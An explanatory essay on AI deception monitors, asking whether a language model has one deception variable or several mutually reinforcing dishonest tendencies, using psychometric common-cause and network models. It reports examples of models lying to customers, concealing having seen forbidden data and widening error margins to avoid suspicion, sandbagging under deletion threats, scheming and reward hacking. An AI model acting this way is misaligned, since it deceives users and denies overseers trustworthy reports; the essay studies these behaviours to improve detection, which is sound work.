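# Does a language model have one deception variable, or several dishonest tendencies that resemble one?

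## What deception monitors measure and what a deception variable would be

A deception monitor estimates whether a language model is misleading the people who use or test it. Some monitors are language models that assess another model's output. Others analyse the numbers that a model computes internally while it writes. Developers already monitor their models for misbehaviour on a large scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, describes a monitor that covers all external use in which the model operates tools. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information into its written reasoning, which is one reason to want monitors that use the model's internal computations.

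Suppose a model answers questions from the public for a drug company. Its instructions mention that the company recalled a painkiller over possible contamination, and that a manager would rather talk about the packaging. When a customer asks why the painkiller was recalled, the model says the packaging was defective. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) uses this exchange. If a monitor flagged the answer as deceptive, the model's builders might take the flag as a warning about its conduct elsewhere. They might then check the code it has written for sabotage and look for false results among the tests it has reported.

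A false statement about packaging is evidence about code only if something connects the two behaviours. The simplest connection would be a *deception variable*, a single internal state of a model that causes many different deceptive behaviours.

Some of the case for internal monitors leans towards a single deception variable. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the Deception Team at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, raises the worry that a model could deceive its evaluators, pass, and later do harm, for example by poisoning the data that will train its successors. The team argue that when a model deceives, its computations represent that fact somewhere, because a consistent false story requires some record of the truth. They except a model that has merely learned to answer "No" when asked whether it is misaligned (that is, whether its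 goals depart from those its developers intended). The argument is plausible for elaborate deception, but it shows at most that each deception leaves some internal trace, and a false recall notice and a sabotaged program might leave different ones. Treating deception and sabotage together has nevertheless worked in practice for FAR.AI, whose *SynthDeception* (2026) reports that detectors trained on a large collection of deception data can outperform monitors that see only a model's actions at catching both.

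### Kinds of dishonest behaviour

*Lying* means saying something false while knowing it to be false. The hard part is establishing that knowledge. Hopkins and colleagues first ask a model a question neutrally to record what it appears to believe, then ask again under pressure, such as a role to play or a threat. If the answers conflict, they have a candidate lie, which another model checks against the known facts. That check changed about a quarter of the labels. Even so, the painkiller case remains doubtful, because a model playing a press officer may just be writing a character's lines. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a related problem with models that researchers had deliberately trained to lie. Often, nobody could verify that these models believed the opposite of what they said.

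A model can also *mislead by omission*. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an episode in which an early version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted that number without disclosing that it had seen the answer, and widened the stated margin of error so that the result would not look suspiciously exact. The number was correct, so a monitor that scores only false statements could easily have passed the submission.

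*Sycophancy* is agreement with a user against what the model otherwise appears to believe. For example, a model gives the right date under neutral questioning but endorses a wrong one when a user insists on it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines *sandbagging* as the concealment of a model's true capabilities. In one test by Hopkins and colleagues, the prompt threatens a chess-playing model with deletion if its rating exceeds 1,200, and the model passes over a move that leads to mate in two.

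Safety researchers worry most about *scheming*, in which a model uses strategic deception to defeat safety tests and controls. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. For example, a scheming model might pretend to be helpful throughout testing and turn against its developers after release.

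These categories overlap because "lying" describes a means, "sandbagging" describes what the model hides, and "scheming" describes the purpose. A scheming model might sandbag on a test and then lie about its effort. If researchers count one transcript under two headings, the two behaviours will appear correlated even if nothing inside the model links them.

Deceptive acts also differ in how much planning they involve. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect's camouflage misleads predators without any action by the insect. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs to change an opponent's beliefs. Some sycophancy may be closer to the opossum's instinct than to the poker player's bluff, with the model changing its answer in response to a cue. Smith and colleagues expect the more reflexive kinds of deception to run on separate,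 special-purpose mechanisms, so a detector might catch every instance of strategic deception and miss the reflexive kinds. It is seldom possible to tell from the output which kind occurred, so *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) treats deceptive-looking output and a deceptive mechanism as separate things to establish.

### How researchers read and change a model's internal state

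As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment. These lists, called *activations*, encode the model's internal state, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. People cannot interpret them directly.

A real activation is a list of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The activation (3, 1) can be drawn as a point on a map, and a *direction* in activation space as an arrow on the same map, such as (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, which is how far the activation extends along the arrow. Researchers look for directions along which this score tracks some concept. One way to find such a direction, which Anthropic used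 for concepts such as awareness of being tested, is to record activations on prompts that involve the concept and on matched prompts that do not, then subtract one set's average from the other's.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property such as deception. The most common type, the linear probe, computes a score like the 2.6 above and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. To judge a probe without choosing a threshold, researchers often report its *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random deceptive case higher than a random honest one. For example, if a probe gives two deceptive answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers 0.6 and 0.2, it ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many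 false alarms, particularly where deception is rare.

To learn what a state does, researchers have to change it rather than only read it. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. In the example, adding twice the arrow gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the score from 2.6 to 4.6. Behaviour does not always change as predictably as the score. Anthropic used a direction associated with unsafe and risky code to steer a model that was hunting for login credentials. Steering against the direction led the model to pursue its task by ordinary means. Moderate steering along the direction also reduced the hunting, because the model refused the task more often.

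*Ablation* removes a direction. In the example, it subtracts 2.6 times the arrow, which leaves (1.44, −1.08) and a score of zero. If a behaviour persists after ablation, either it did not depend much on that direction or the model could produce it another way.

Steering and ablation alter activations during a particular run, whereas *fine-tuning* changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Taylor and colleagues made sandbagging models for a contest between two teams of researchers by fine-tuning copies of an existing model to do badly on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The password let them confirm that the models could still do well on those tests.

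The last tool is *correlation*, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Here the quantities are *indicators*, observed behaviours or test scores that serve as evidence about a hidden state. A correlation between lying and sandbagging means little unless we know whether the researchers compared, say, twenty different models or one model in twenty situations, because the two comparisons can give different correlations.

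### Three claims that share a name

Saying that models have a deception variable can mean that some models are more deceptive than others across all settings. Hopkins and colleagues found overall lie rates of 20.1% for Qwen3-235B and 41.7% for GPT-OSS-120B, but a model can have a high average because it lies often in one kind of setting. Within one model family, they found that larger models lied less than smaller ones in some settings, but the rate rose from 51% to 78% in tests of whether a model explains its answers faithfully.

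A deception variable could also mean that a single model moves between an honest and a deceptive state as its situation changes. In the same tests, every model lied more than 76% of the time in sandbagging scenarios, while lie rates stayed below about 32% in scenarios built around sycophancy. This is weak evidence for a switch between states, because the prompts differ in how much pressure they put on the model and in what they ask for. Better evidence would be a change of circumstances, such as a threat of deletion, that raised lying, omission and sandbagging together in one model.

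The most specific claim is that, within a single response, one state drives the deceptive words as the model writes them. Anthropic's account of the leaked answer comes closest to showing what this might look like. The researchers tracked *features*, which are directions that they extract automatically from the model's activations and label by the texts that activate them most. No worrying feature was active when the model wrote its over-broad search. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as the model chose its margin of error. This timing fits a state that accompanies concealment. It doesn't show that one state drove the deceptive words, because several features with different labels were active and a feature can be active without causing anything.

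*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) gives an example of that last possibility. When Ghosh asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, they affirmed between 41% and 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. The readings of truth probes shifted to match. Ablating the truth directions reduced the effect by at most 13%, so the probes were measuring something that accompanied the answers but did little to produce them.

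None of these claims implies the others. Suppose model A lies on 40 of 100 tasks and sandbags on 40, while model B lies on 10 and sandbags on 10. Lying and sandbagging are then perfectly correlated across the two models. But model A might never do both on the same task, in which case a lie on one task would indicate that the model was not sandbagging on it.

For the builders in the painkiller case, an overall ranking of models would be a reason to trust this model less than its rivals. A shift into a deceptive state would be a reason to doubt whatever else the model did in the same situation. Only a state that causes each deceptive response would justify expecting the probe that flagged the recall answer to also fire when the model writes sabotaged code.

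### One hidden cause or several connected tendencies

At any of these levels, behaviours may occur together for different reasons. Psychologists have long disagreed about why test scores correlate and why symptoms of mental illness occur together, and they have proposed two rival structures as explanations.

In a *common-cause model*, which psychologists also call a reflective or latent variable model, one hidden variable produces the correlations among the indicators. An infection gives a patient both a cough and a fever, but the cough doesn't cause the fever. In the same way, lying, omission and sandbagging would rise together because one state causes all of them. Smith and colleagues describe the easiest case for a detector as a "deception" feature that must activate whenever the model deceives or lies. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*,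 call such a match between a mental description and an internal variable a simple correspondence. Their example is the "refusal direction", which reliably makes a model refuse a request. They doubt that every state of interest has a matching internal variable.

In a *network model*, the tendencies influence one another directly, with no shared hidden cause. For example, poor sleep makes a person tired, tiredness makes work go badly, and worry about work spoils the next night's sleep. Similarly, a language model that has underperformed on a test might misreport its effort, then leave out the log that would expose the false report. Each tendency might also help the others grow during training. This version of the network model is called mutualism. The behaviours would be correlated, so a probe trained on a mixture of them might seem to detect a single deception variable when it was detecting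 some of each behaviour.

A chess program can favour a certain kind of attack without any component that represents that attack, because it chooses each move through a general search. Smith and colleagues give this as an example of a regularity in behaviour with no common mechanical cause, and they leave open whether deception in some future models could be similar.

Which structure is correct determines what detectors a developer needs. If dishonest tendencies have a common cause, one good detector may suffice, even for kinds of deception that nobody has yet listed. But training that hid the shared state from that detector would make it miss all of them. If the tendencies form a network, a developer may need a detector for each one, and would then miss any tendency that nobody had thought of. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for one such tendency,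 reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on its task.

FAR.AI's *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports agreement among roughly 25 researchers that anyone proposing a detector must specify what it is meant to detect. In a vote, 12 of 15 said it was essential to also document how the detector performs on kinds of data outside its training. Early results give reason for caution. In the contest that Taylor and colleagues ran, deception probes correctly pointed to one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms over harmless quirks. A developer who wrongly assumes that different kinds of dishonesty share a cause also risks the opposite error of taking a lie detector's failure to flag anything as evidence that the model's code is safe.

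## The case for a single common cause

The idea that one hidden variable can explain many test scores comes from research on intelligence. The British psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, compared how boys at a preparatory school ranked in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling musical notes apart. Every pair of abilities correlated positively, from 0.40 between music and pitch to 0.83 between classics and French. Psychologists call it a *positive manifold* when nearly all indicators correlate positively.

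Spearman also noticed an order in the correlations. French, English, music and pitch all correlated more strongly with classics than with mathematics. He concluded that every ability depends on one common function to different degrees, and that classics depends on it most. He called this function general intelligence, which psychologists later called *g*. After correcting for measurement error, he estimated that *g* correlated 0.99 with classics and 0.70 with music. He did not try to identify the function, and allowed that it might be a group of functions.

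Some closely related tests, such as two Latin exercises or two French ones, correlated with each other more strongly than g alone could explain. Tests of dishonesty could have the same problem. Two sycophancy tests with similar wording might correlate partly because of that wording.

### The equation and its two signatures

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, give the usual form of the common-cause model:

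Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the score on indicator i, such as how often a language model lies under pressure, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The hidden variable η (eta) is the same for every indicator and by convention has the same scale as the scores. The *loading*, λᵢ (lambda), is how strongly η affects that indicator. The term εᵢ (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the score, including measurement error and causes specific to that indicator. In the simplest version, the ε terms are independent of η and of one another.

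Suppose that lying, omission, sandbagging and sycophancy have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If a model's η is one unit above average, its expected score is 0.9 above average for lying but only 0.6 for sycophancy. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in scores that η explains, which is 81% for lying and 36% for sycophancy.

The common-cause model has two signatures. One is *local independence*, meaning that the indicators are independent once η is fixed. If several language models all have an η of exactly 1, they share the same λᵢη on any given indicator, so their scores differ only through the ε terms, which are independent. Knowing that one of these language models lies more than the rest therefore doesn't help predict whether it also sandbags more.

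The other signature concerns the size of the correlations. For scores on this scale, the correlation between two indicators is the average of their product:

XᵢXⱼ = λᵢλⱼη² + λᵢηεⱼ + λⱼηεᵢ + εᵢεⱼ

The average of η² is 1, because that is its variance. The other three terms average zero, because they multiply independent quantities whose averages are zero. The correlation, rᵢⱼ, is therefore λᵢλⱼ. Lying and omission should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and sandbagging and sycophancy at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Four indicators can form two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two correlations gives the same answer each time:

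| Pairing | Correlations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| r₁₂ · r₃₄ | 0.72 × 0.42 | 0.3024 |
| r₁₃ · r₂₄ | 0.63 × 0.48 | 0.3024 |
| r₁₄ · r₂₃ | 0.54 × 0.56 | 0.3024 |

The products match because each contains all four loadings exactly once. The difference between two such products is a *tetrad*, and under this model every tetrad must be zero. If lying also led directly to omission, raising their correlation from 0.72 to 0.80, the first product would become 0.336 while the others stayed the same, so the tetrads containing it would no longer be zero. Researchers can therefore test a claim about an unobserved variable. They can also calculate its loadings from the correlations. For example, r₁₂ × r₁₃ ÷ r₂₃ is 0.81, the square of the loading for lying.

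Real data seldom fit exactly. Spearman's correlations for classics, French, English and mathematics give products of 0.531, 0.523 and 0.469, the last about 12% lower than the first. Even tetrads of zero would not have shown that there was a single common cause. The textbook chapter *Constructs and Latent Variables in Psychometrics* warns that different causal structures can sometimes produce them.

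### A cause or a summary

The arithmetic is the same whether or not η exists. On the *realist* reading, η exists before anyone tests for it and causes the scores, while on the alternative reading it only summarises them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, illustrate the difference with socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise increases a person's socioeconomic status, but the status does not cause the pay rise. Principal components, which compress many scores into a few, are also summaries. Borsboom (2006) points out that they are calculated from the scores, much as a total is calculated from its parts, so they cannot have caused the scores.

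Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that anyone who uses the common-cause model is committed to realism about the cause. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test. Under the model, Jane may still be more intelligent, and the probability of such a mistake can be calculated. If intelligence were just the score, ranking John higher could not be a mistake. A summary of item scores is also specific to one test. The total of items a and b is a different quantity from the total of items b and c, so if intelligence were only a summary, it would make no sense to say that both tests measure the same thing.

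Developers already take a realist view of deception when they call a monitor's alarm false, because they assume there is a fact, separate from the monitor's score, about whether the model was deceiving anyone. But that fact might concern only the answer in question, so this argument doesn't establish a general deception variable. It shows what people commit themselves to when they use this equation to measure one.

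Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017), in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model*, argue that only a causal reading justifies focusing on what indicators share. Their example is healthy eating. One person eats vegetables because of a large garden, and another avoids sugar because of strict parents. Both habits count fully towards a healthy diet, even though their causes have nothing in common. Likewise, a developer measuring the harm a model's dishonesty does should count all of the dishonesty. Discarding whatever is specific to sandbagging or sycophancy makes sense only if the shared part has a common cause that the developer wants to find.

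Van Bork and colleagues note that g, the general factor of intelligence, can help to predict success at school whether or not it exists. An overall dishonesty score could likewise be useful as a summary, for example to help a company choose between two models. But a summary of four tested behaviours gives no reason to expect anything about a fifth, whereas a real variable that causes the four may well cause the fifth too.

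### Why a language model might have such a variable

One argument for a single common cause is that a language model has a fixed number of weights, and a shared computation uses fewer of them than many separate ones would. Suppose a model has to produce five kinds of dishonesty on ten subjects. Separate machinery for every combination would take 50 parts, whereas one part for each kind and one for each subject would take 15. If every kind also requires the model to keep track of the truth while writing something else, a single shared part could do this for all five. The model would also learn that part faster than one used only for sandbagging, because examples of every kind of dishonesty would train it.

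Indirect evidence for a single common cause comes from *emergent misalignment*, the broad misbehaviour that can appear after researchers fine-tune a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example, as one would expect if the broad change is the easier way to learn the task. But a search on one dataset could miss a narrow solution, and the misbehaviour was uneven across questions. That unevenness could come from one variable that affects some answers more than others, or from several variables.

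The argument from economy also doesn't settle what the shared part would be. Lying, omission and honest answers all require a record of the truth, so the simplest shared part might be a record of facts that is active in both honest and dishonest responses. Reflexive sycophancy might require only a direct response to the user's insistence, without any record of facts.

Another reason to expect a shared variable is that models learn from text by and about recognisable types of speaker. If a web page says that the moon landings were staged, its next claim about vaccines is more likely than usual to be false, so a model can predict the next words better if it works out what sort of writer it is reading. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models represent truthful and untruthful types of speaker. They found that a probe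 could predict whether an answer would be truthful before the model had written it, and that fine-tuning a model on one set of facts also made it more truthful about other topics. Both results fit a representation that spans many subjects. But an untruthful speaker may sincerely believe what they say, so the type a model learns could cover honest error as well as deceit.

Researchers have also found directions that seem to track honesty. In 2023, work on *representation engineering* popularised the search for directions that represent whole concepts, including honesty. In *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. A probe trained on English lies did equally well in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

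Nyoma's results are weaker evidence for a common cause than those scores suggest. In the test across subjects, every lie followed an invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise the game. The direction also failed to control whether the model was honest. Adding it in eight honest cases produced incoherent text, and subtracting it in eight deceptive cases never made the model tell the truth.

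### Three candidates for the hidden variable

These arguments do not all support the same variable. A *deception state* in the strict sense would be active when a model aims to give someone a false belief. To separate deception from behavior that resembles it, Shkolnikov asks, among other things, whether misleading the recipient helped to cause the output and whether the aim came from the model or from its instructions. A monitor that read such a state would be the most useful kind, since it would catch lies, omissions and sandbagging without reacting to honest mistakes.

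Nyoma tried to isolate something like this in GPT-2, a small early language model. One copy learned to answer correctly unless a trigger appeared in the prompt, and another learned only the wrong answers. When both gave the same wrong answers, the first copy's activations were 2.1 to 2.3 times as complex on Nyoma's measure. The difference could reflect a conflict between the wrong answers and the facts the first copy had learned. But only that copy's prompts contained the trigger, which may have changed the activations by itself.

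A deception state might also be short-lived. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) gave models moral dilemmas in which honesty has a downside, and found that the longer they reasoned, the less often they recommended deception. The paper suggests this happens because deceptive answers occupy small, unstable regions of the space of possible answers. If so, a monitor that read only the end of a response could miss deception that the model had considered and dropped. Several small regions could also mean that there are several separate states instead of one.

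The variable could instead be a *persona*, the character whose words the model is producing. The argument from types of speaker supports this possibility most directly. A persona monitor might give early warning that a model had slipped into the role of a swindler, but it could miss a lie told in the model's usual helpful persona. Narrow training might cause emergent misalignment by changing the persona, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution. It reproduced the misbehaviour, but found only limited evidence for a stable internal signature and traced much of the apparently rapid return to good behaviour to the length of the training responses.

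The broadest candidate is a *general disposition to behave well*. Models with more of it would lie less, write safer code, and refuse dangerous requests more reliably. A low reading on a monitor for this disposition would be a good reason to distrust a model, but it would not be evidence that the model had deceived anyone.

The candidates predict different alarms:

| What the model does | Deception state | Dishonest persona | Disposition to behave well |
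|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a customer that a contaminated drug had faulty packaging | Alarm | Alarm if the model has taken on a deceitful role | Alarm |
| Writes a swindler's dialogue for a novelist | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Speaks as a scholar of 1500 who is sincerely wrong | No alarm | Alarm if the persona covers error | No alarm |
| Openly writes malware on request | No alarm | Probably no alarm | Alarm |
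| Tells a grieving user a comforting lie | Alarm | Probably no alarm | Probably no alarm |

A probe that flags the drug company's answer could be detecting any of the three. Its developers would learn more by testing it on the swindler's dialogue and the malware, where the predictions differ.

### Does a good fit show that the variable exists?

The obvious objection to the common-cause model is that an equation can fit the scores even when nothing real corresponds to η. Borsboom and colleagues accept this, although they are realists. They cite a demonstration in which a researcher treated people's coin tosses as answers to a test. The answers fit a standard hidden-variable model perfectly, though no ability was involved. This case is extreme because coin tosses don't correlate and would give loadings of zero in the equation above, whereas a positive manifold at least needs some explanation.

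Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson offered a different explanation, in which the mind contains many small "bonds" and each test draws on a random selection of them. Tests correlate because their selections overlap, and the expected tetrads are zero. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, replies that bonds which can help with any test are just general ability divided into parts. That may justify g as a description, but it would not help much in building a deception monitor, because thousands of small shared parts need not lie along one direction that a probe could read.

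Even where a shared factor exists, researchers can mislabel it. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 language models and found a component common to the answers. It partly reflected how readily a model endorsed statements about having feelings and bodily experiences, which most of the questionnaires were not designed to measure. A factor drawn from tests of dishonesty might similarly reflect how readily a model plays a role.

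Correlations also cannot show whether language models are deceptive by degrees or fall into an honest type and a deceptive type. Borsboom and colleagues explain that a statistical model with one continuous factor implies the same correlations as one with two distinct types, so developers could not tell from a good fit which description is right.

A more serious difficulty is that a variable that explains differences between individuals may do nothing inside any of them. Borsboom and colleagues imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He recalls Fibonacci, adds the last two numbers and writes 13, and general intelligence is not one of those steps. They also cite simulations in which most individuals had different hidden structures, yet a model with one or two factors fitted the population very well. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden conclude that g could cause differences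 between people without causing any one person's answers. Weinberger objects that a hidden variable must act within individuals to be a cause at all. Borsboom responds to this claim in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015). Monitoring requires a variable that meets Weinberger's stricter standard, because an alarm concerns a single response.

That standard is easier to test in language models than in people. To learn whether a hidden variable works the same way within a person as between people, a psychologist would have to give one person the same test many times and erase their memory of it after each attempt. Researchers can routinely do the equivalent with a language model, because each run can start afresh from the same prompt. Van Bork and colleagues observe that psychologists also can't directly change a person's intelligence to see whether the answers change. With a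 language model, researchers can at least try to change a hidden variable directly, by shifting the model's activations along a particular direction.

Evidence can therefore count against the realist hypothesis in ways that it can't count against a summary. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt separate the basic equation from a stronger, *structural* claim that outside influences affect the indicators only through η, and that only η, not the indicators, affects anything else. They tested the structural claim on a well-known life-satisfaction questionnaire, using data on who later died, and found strong evidence against it. If a change to a model's training reduced lying but left sandbagging unchanged, the structural claim would be false for those two behaviours, even if the equation had fitted their correlations well.

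## The case for tendencies that strengthen one another

The common-cause model does not allow one dishonest act to lead to another. A network model relies only on such effects, and enough of them can make all the dishonest tendencies correlate positively without any deception variable.

### How separate tendencies come to correlate

Intelligence researchers borrowed the mathematics from ecology. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues imagine comparing several small lakes. In their example, lakes with cleaner water also have more plants and more kinds of animals, so all the measures correlate positively. A factor analysis, which estimates loadings from correlations, would find a strong general factor. But biologists wouldn't need a single quality of lakes to explain it, because the species in a lake affect one another.

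Van der Maas and colleagues propose that mental abilities develop in a similar way, which they call mutualism. A better short-term memory helps a child to learn strategies for solving problems, and good strategies make short-term memory more efficient. To describe this growth, they adapt an equation that biologists use for animal populations:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing. The growth rate aᵢ sets how quickly the ability develops. The limit Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach alone, since the first term shrinks to zero as xᵢ approaches Kᵢ. The interaction weight Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and Σ adds up the help from all the other abilities. People differ in their growth rates and limits, but the weights are the same for everyone.

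Growth stops when dxᵢ/dt is zero. Setting the right-hand side to zero, dividing by aᵢxᵢ and multiplying by Kᵢ gives Kᵢ − xᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ = 0. Each ability therefore settles at:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

An ability's final level is its own limit plus the amount the other abilities add to it. The growth rates affect only how soon it reaches that level.

The same equations could describe a language model's tendencies to lie, omit and sandbag as they grow during training. The limit for each tendency might depend on how often training rewards that behaviour directly. Suppose that every interaction weight is 0.2. If all three limits are 3, each tendency settles at 5, because 3 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 5. Other limits give other results:

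| Language model | Limits (lying, omission, sandbagging) | Final levels | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| B | 4.8, 3, 3 | 7, 5.5, 5.5 | 6 |
| C | 3, 4.8, 3 | 5.5, 7, 5.5 | 6 |
| D | 3.6, 3.6, 3.6 | 6, 6, 6 | 6 |

Model B differs from model A only in its limit for lying, but it also omits and sandbags more. This spillover is what makes the tendencies correlate across models. To find out how strongly, we can solve the three equations together:

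x₁ = (5/18)(4K₁ + K₂ + K₃)

x₂ = (5/18)(K₁ + 4K₂ + K₃)

The solution for x₃ has the same form. Suppose the limits vary independently from one language model to the next, all with variance V. The factor 5/18 doesn't affect correlations, so we can ignore it. The variance of each level is (4² + 1² + 1²)V = 18V. To find the covariance of lying and omission, which is their correlation before rescaling, we multiply the two coefficients of each limit and add the products: (4 × 1 + 1 × 4 + 1 × 1)V = 9V. Dividing 9V by 18V gives a correlation of 0.5, which is the same for the other two pairs.

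A one-factor model fits these correlations perfectly. If each tendency has a loading of √0.5, or about 0.71, the product of any two loadings is 0.5. A researcher who saw only the correlations could conclude that a hidden variable explained half the variation in each behaviour, although the equations contain no such variable.

The perfect fit is unsurprising with three indicators, because there are three loadings to choose and only three correlations to match. But larger sets also fit perfectly if all the weights are equal and all the limits have the same variance, because every pair of tendencies then has the same correlation and every tetrad is zero. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each and set every weight to 0.05. The correlations were close to 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted well. When they set the weights to zero, the correlations disappeared.

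The weights don't have to be equal to produce a positive manifold. In another simulation, van der Maas and colleagues drew them at random, and about 5% were negative, meaning that some abilities hindered others. The correlations varied more but were otherwise similar. When abilities strengthened others in their own group more than those outside it, the simulation produced four correlated group factors, much like the pattern in real intelligence tests. But the weights do have to be small. In the example with three tendencies, weights of 0.5 or more would make lying, omission and sandbagging grow without limit.

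Models B, C and D have the same average level for different reasons. Van der Maas and colleagues make the same point about people. One person may score well because of an exceptionally high limit for memory, another because of a high limit for language, and a third because none of their limits is low. In the table, the total of a model's limits predicts its average level exactly, but the total isn't a common cause because no part of the system computes it or responds to it.

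### A general score as an index

If mutualism is correct, a general score summarizes its components but doesn't cause them. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014) draws this conclusion about g and compares it to the Dow Jones average of share prices. On this view, a search for the gene or brain area behind g will fail. The paper allows that components of intelligence, such as working memory, may have brain processes of their own. Likewise, researchers might find one internal direction that controls sandbagging and another that controls sycophancy, even if no single direction controls dishonesty in general.

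The distinction also affects how researchers should build a test. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, give the example of a set of mediocre thermometers. Temperature causes all their readings, so adding thermometers improves the estimate, and one can replace another. Adding a component to an index, however, changes what the index measures. No set of tests is then uniquely correct, and the best choice is whichever predicts what the user cares about. The 2014 paper suggests that an intelligence index could include the number of books a person owns, if such features of the environment help abilities to grow. A dishonesty index could similarly include facts about training, such as how often it rewarded cheating.

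A single general score also summarizes much of how language models differ in ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that scores on six benchmarks all correlated positively, though the correlation between writing code and one test of difficult general knowledge was only 0.04. Across 19 models, a single principal component accounted for 90% of the variation in five of the benchmarks. A principal component only summarizes the scores, so this result doesn't show why they rise together. Bigger models with more training data might do better at everything, which would be a common cause, or skills might help one another develop.

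Under mutualism, a high loading also doesn't show whether a variable mainly influences the others or is mainly influenced by them. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated sixteen abilities twice, first with the sixteenth strongly influencing all the others, then with all the others strongly influencing the sixteenth. The sixteenth ability had the highest loading in both simulations. Similarly, if omission had the highest loading among a language model's dishonest behaviours, it might be the main source of the others or mainly their result. Training the model not to omit things would help much more if omission were the source.

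### Symptoms that cause one another

In *Comorbidity* (2010), Cramer, Waldorp and colleagues applied similar reasoning to mental illness. About 45% of people who meet the criteria for one mental disorder also receive another diagnosis. Researchers usually explain this by supposing that two hidden disorders are related and that each causes its own symptoms. Cramer and colleagues suggest instead that the symptoms cause one another. For example, insomnia causes fatigue, which causes poor concentration. Poor concentration can lead to worry and thoughts of inferiority, which cause more sleepless nights.

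On this account, insomnia is part of depression rather than a measure of it. Two disorders occur together because they share *bridge symptoms*, which belong to both and through which one disorder can bring on the other. For example, fatigue and poor concentration are symptoms of both depression and generalised anxiety.

Borsboom (2017), in *A network theory of mental disorders*, contrasts this with a lung tumour that makes a patient cough blood, feel chest pain and run short of breath. Removing the tumour relieves all three symptoms. Psychiatrists have not found an equivalent of the tumour for most mental disorders, and Borsboom thinks this is because there isn't one. He defines links between symptoms causally, so insomnia is linked to fatigue if changing a person's insomnia would change the probability that they are fatigued.

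Strong links between symptoms can keep a disorder going after its original cause has gone. Borsboom calls this *hysteresis* and gives the example of grief. After a death, a person may have all the symptoms of depression. If the links are weak, the symptoms gradually fade, but if the links are strong, the symptoms sustain one another and the person stays depressed.

Mutualism describes lasting differences that build up over years, whereas a symptom network describes states that come and go. For language models, mutualism would be a theory of training, and a symptom network would be closer to a theory of what happens during a conversation.

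### What could interact in a language model

In a conversation, a language model's earlier answers, including any lies, are part of the input for its next one. Suppose the drug company's model has told a customer that the painkiller had defective packaging, and the customer asks what the defect was. The model now has to admit the lie, dodge the question or invent a defect, so the first lie has made a second one more likely.

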